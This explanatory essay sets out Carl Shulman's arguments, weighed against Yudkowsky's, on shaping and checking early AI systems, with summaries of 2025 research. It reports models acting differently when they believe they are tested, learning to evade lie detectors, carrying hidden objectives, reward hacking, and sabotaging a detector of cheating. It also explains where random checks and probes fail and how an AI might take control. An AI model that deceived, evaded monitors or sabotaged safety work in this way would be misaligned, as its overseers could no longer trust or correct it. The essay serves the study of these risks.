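Shulman expects early AI systems to be easier to shape because they are worse at judging when they could get away with something. An AI that is honest only when a lie would be caught has to judge every situation correctly to avoid detection. Developers can create situations in which a lie looks safe but will be caught, and training then weakens whatever produced the lie. He compared this to human evolution, in which people who cheated whenever they thought nobody was watching often slipped up and lost their reputations, so actually being trustworthy was, to some extent, the easiest way to seem trustworthy.

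He also told Patel that checking a few outputs affects an AI much more than occasional policing affects people. If the police solved one crime in a million, criminals could ignore them. But when developers train a model on the mistakes in a sample of its work, they change every later copy. If 1 percent of a model's outputs contain serious violations, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some. If only one output in a million contains one, the chance of finding any is about 0.1 percent. Random checks can therefore suppress frequent misconduct, but they will probably miss an AI that misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity to take control. Shulman's constructed situations are meant to expose that kind of AI.

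He admitted that the method has serious weaknesses. An AI that lies only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it behaves almost exactly like an honest one. People may also reward dishonesty by accident. Many people give the wrong answer to the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, so an AI could earn better ratings from them by giving that answer too, and it may learn to tell people what they want to hear.

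Yudkowsky doubts that training gives an AI the intended goal. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect failure, he pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet produced people who don't pursue that goal. Patel raised the same worry, and Shulman agreed that people use contraception and that rich countries have few children. But Shulman drew a more hopeful lesson from how individuals learn. Our brains learn from rewards such as food and pleasure, so a machine that stimulated the brain's reward system directly ought to be irresistible. Yet many people say they would refuse it because they care about their real children, not just about feeling that their children are well. A mind can therefore learn to care about something in the world even when there is an easier way to get reward.

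This shows that training can go well, but not how to make that happen. Some people do like the idea of the pleasure machine. Shulman therefore wanted experiments on how different kinds of training lead to different motives.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to consult rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. In tests unlike those used in training, covert actions fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent. This supports Shulman's view that training can exert strong pressure on present systems. But the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory, where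 Yudkowsky is most concerned about how models behave.

### Lie detection

Researchers may be able to find an AI's motives in its internal activity even if its behavior can't reveal them. Shulman thought a working lie detector for AI was possible because, at least at first, training doesn't shape a network's internals to resist inspection. An AI that had planned a takeover would probably also have to represent that plan somewhere in its network.

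Patel raised Yudkowsky's objection that researchers could barely explain what a few neurons were doing, while large models contain enormous numbers of them and one neuron may help represent many ideas. Shulman replied that a lie detector doesn't require a full explanation of the network. Researchers can train an AI to argue convincingly for statements that they know to be true or false, then look for internal patterns that distinguish the lies. They know the right answers, so they can measure how often the detector fails.

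Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a simple detector of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. A linear probe multiplies the activity at many points in the network by fixed weights and adds the results into a score. The researchers trained it on simple examples of honesty and deception, then applied it to harder cases, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. That is impressive for such a simple tool, but it would still miss at least 10,000 of a million deceptive answers, and the researchers did not consider it a reliable enough defense.

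The test becomes harder when developers use the detector during training. Patel asked whether giving a person an electric shock each time a polygraph detected a lie would produce a better liar. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in *AGI Ruin*, where he says that punishing the bad thoughts a detector finds partly encourages better thoughts and partly encourages bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Shulman thought researchers could measure this by rewarding an AI for saying that the sky is green without setting off the detector, and seeing whether it eventually succeeded. If it did, governments would know not to rely on that detector.

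*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes a close equivalent of this experiment, in which a lie detector helped decide which of a model's answers to reward. Under some conditions, the model learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time. It became honest instead when the detector caught enough lies or when training kept the model close enough to its original behavior. Yudkowsky was right that the danger is real, but, as Shulman had hoped, evasion isn't inevitable. Nobody knows whether a detector could stay accurate enough against an AI far more capable than the ones in the study.

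Access to a model's internals and training data can also help people find a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. The successful teams combined several methods, though, and searching the training data was one of the most useful. A goal that arose by accident might leave fewer clues than one researchers planted.

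### Help from AI that people don't fully trust

If some early systems have bad motives, Shulman would still put them to work on alignment while people control the computers they run on. He told Patel that people can check many more things than they can invent. For example, an AI could try to break the security of an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. Someone who didn't understand how the AI did it would still see the banana and know the security had failed. Researchers could use such results to improve the security and try again.

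Much useful alignment work may not require superhuman ideas. Shulman estimated that less than 1 percent of the effort spent on AI went into preventing a takeover. If a government required companies to devote half of their work to it, alignment would receive more than 50 times as much effort, even if the total stayed the same. Automation alone doesn't increase alignment's share in this way. If AI made both alignment and capabilities research ten times as productive, capabilities research would keep its lead.

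Yudkowsky is much less hopeful than Shulman that AI can help with alignment research. He has said that people already struggle to tell which human alignment researchers are right, so they would also struggle to judge an AI's proposals. In *AGI Ruin* he argued that people can't safely check the plans of an AI powerful enough to save the world, and that they have to succeed on the first critical attempt. Shulman agreed that some failures would be irreversible, but he thought researchers could do most of the experiments on weaker systems and build up from there. Alignment also seemed to him more like engineering than like theoretical physics, in which a few exceptional people contribute a great deal.

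Shulman would limit the danger by giving many smaller AIs separate pieces of the problem. Patel again doubted that many ordinary researchers could replace a genius such as Einstein. Shulman replied that somebody else would eventually have discovered general relativity, and that less capable AIs would similarly need more time. A fast takeoff, however, would leave little time for this work.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) shows why separate checks would be necessary. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of trials. An AI alignment researcher that did this would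 be dangerous to rely on. However, the team caught the sabotage and found that most of the wider misbehavior disappeared if the training instructions told the model that the shortcuts were allowed. Shulman hoped to learn this kind of lesson from systems too weak to do lasting damage.

Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, so AI help has arrived earlier than a skeptic might have expected. Shulman's scenario, in which that help averts catastrophe at a late stage, no longer depends on AI suddenly becoming useful in the last few months. But the estimate doesn't show how much of the research made AI safer.

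### A decent human as the standard

Shulman thinks people exaggerate how good the first aligned AI has to be. He told Patel that it needn't be perfect or know exactly what humanity wants. He would aim for something like a sober, ethical person who has promised not to seize power and takes that promise seriously. According to Shulman, Yudkowsky would consider human brain emulations a much better starting point than the AI companies are building. If so, Yudkowsky accepts that a humanlike mind would give people a good chance, and mainly doubts that present methods can produce one.

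Some human qualities matter more than others for preventing a takeover. An AI might have slightly different hopes for the distant future and still refuse to lie or use violence. Such prohibitions are easier to train than good judgment about the whole world, because people can often see at once whether an AI has broken a rule. Each prohibition also rules out some takeover plans. Shulman expected gaps to remain, but thought even moderate limits could let people get more alignment work out of the AI before it could overpower them.

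If the first such AI really wants to help, it can supervise its successors. Shulman proposed that developers make small changes while unchanged copies monitor how each change affects the new version's behavior. He thought such a system could quickly become very stable. This is a more hopeful use of copying than the one in his 2008 em scenario.

Shulman acknowledged that the comparison with a decent human has limits. Patel suggested that internalized rules stop most people from killing their bosses. Shulman thought this was only part of the explanation, because people have similar physical abilities, a murderer can't use the proceeds of a crime to become a million people, and even a dictator needs supporters. An AI population that ran the army and the factories would not face those limits, so ordinary human morality might be too weak to restrain it. A decent human is therefore a reasonable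 standard only if people also keep control of the computers, or if the AI is more reliable than most humans would be with that much power.

### Time to finish the work

Shulman would slow AI development most when AI is close to automating research. He told 80,000 Hours that having two years instead of two months for alignment work at that stage could make an enormous difference. He didn't support the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought a pause then would use up political support before AI was powerful enough for the extra months to matter much. He did agree with a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

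The question came up again in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development and the heads of several rival companies agreed. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. AI now does far more of the research than it did in 2023, so Shulman's objection that a pause would come too early is weaker. He also objected that if only the most cautious companies take part, the least cautious ones gain on them, and this still applies to any voluntary slowdown. He was more open to a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.
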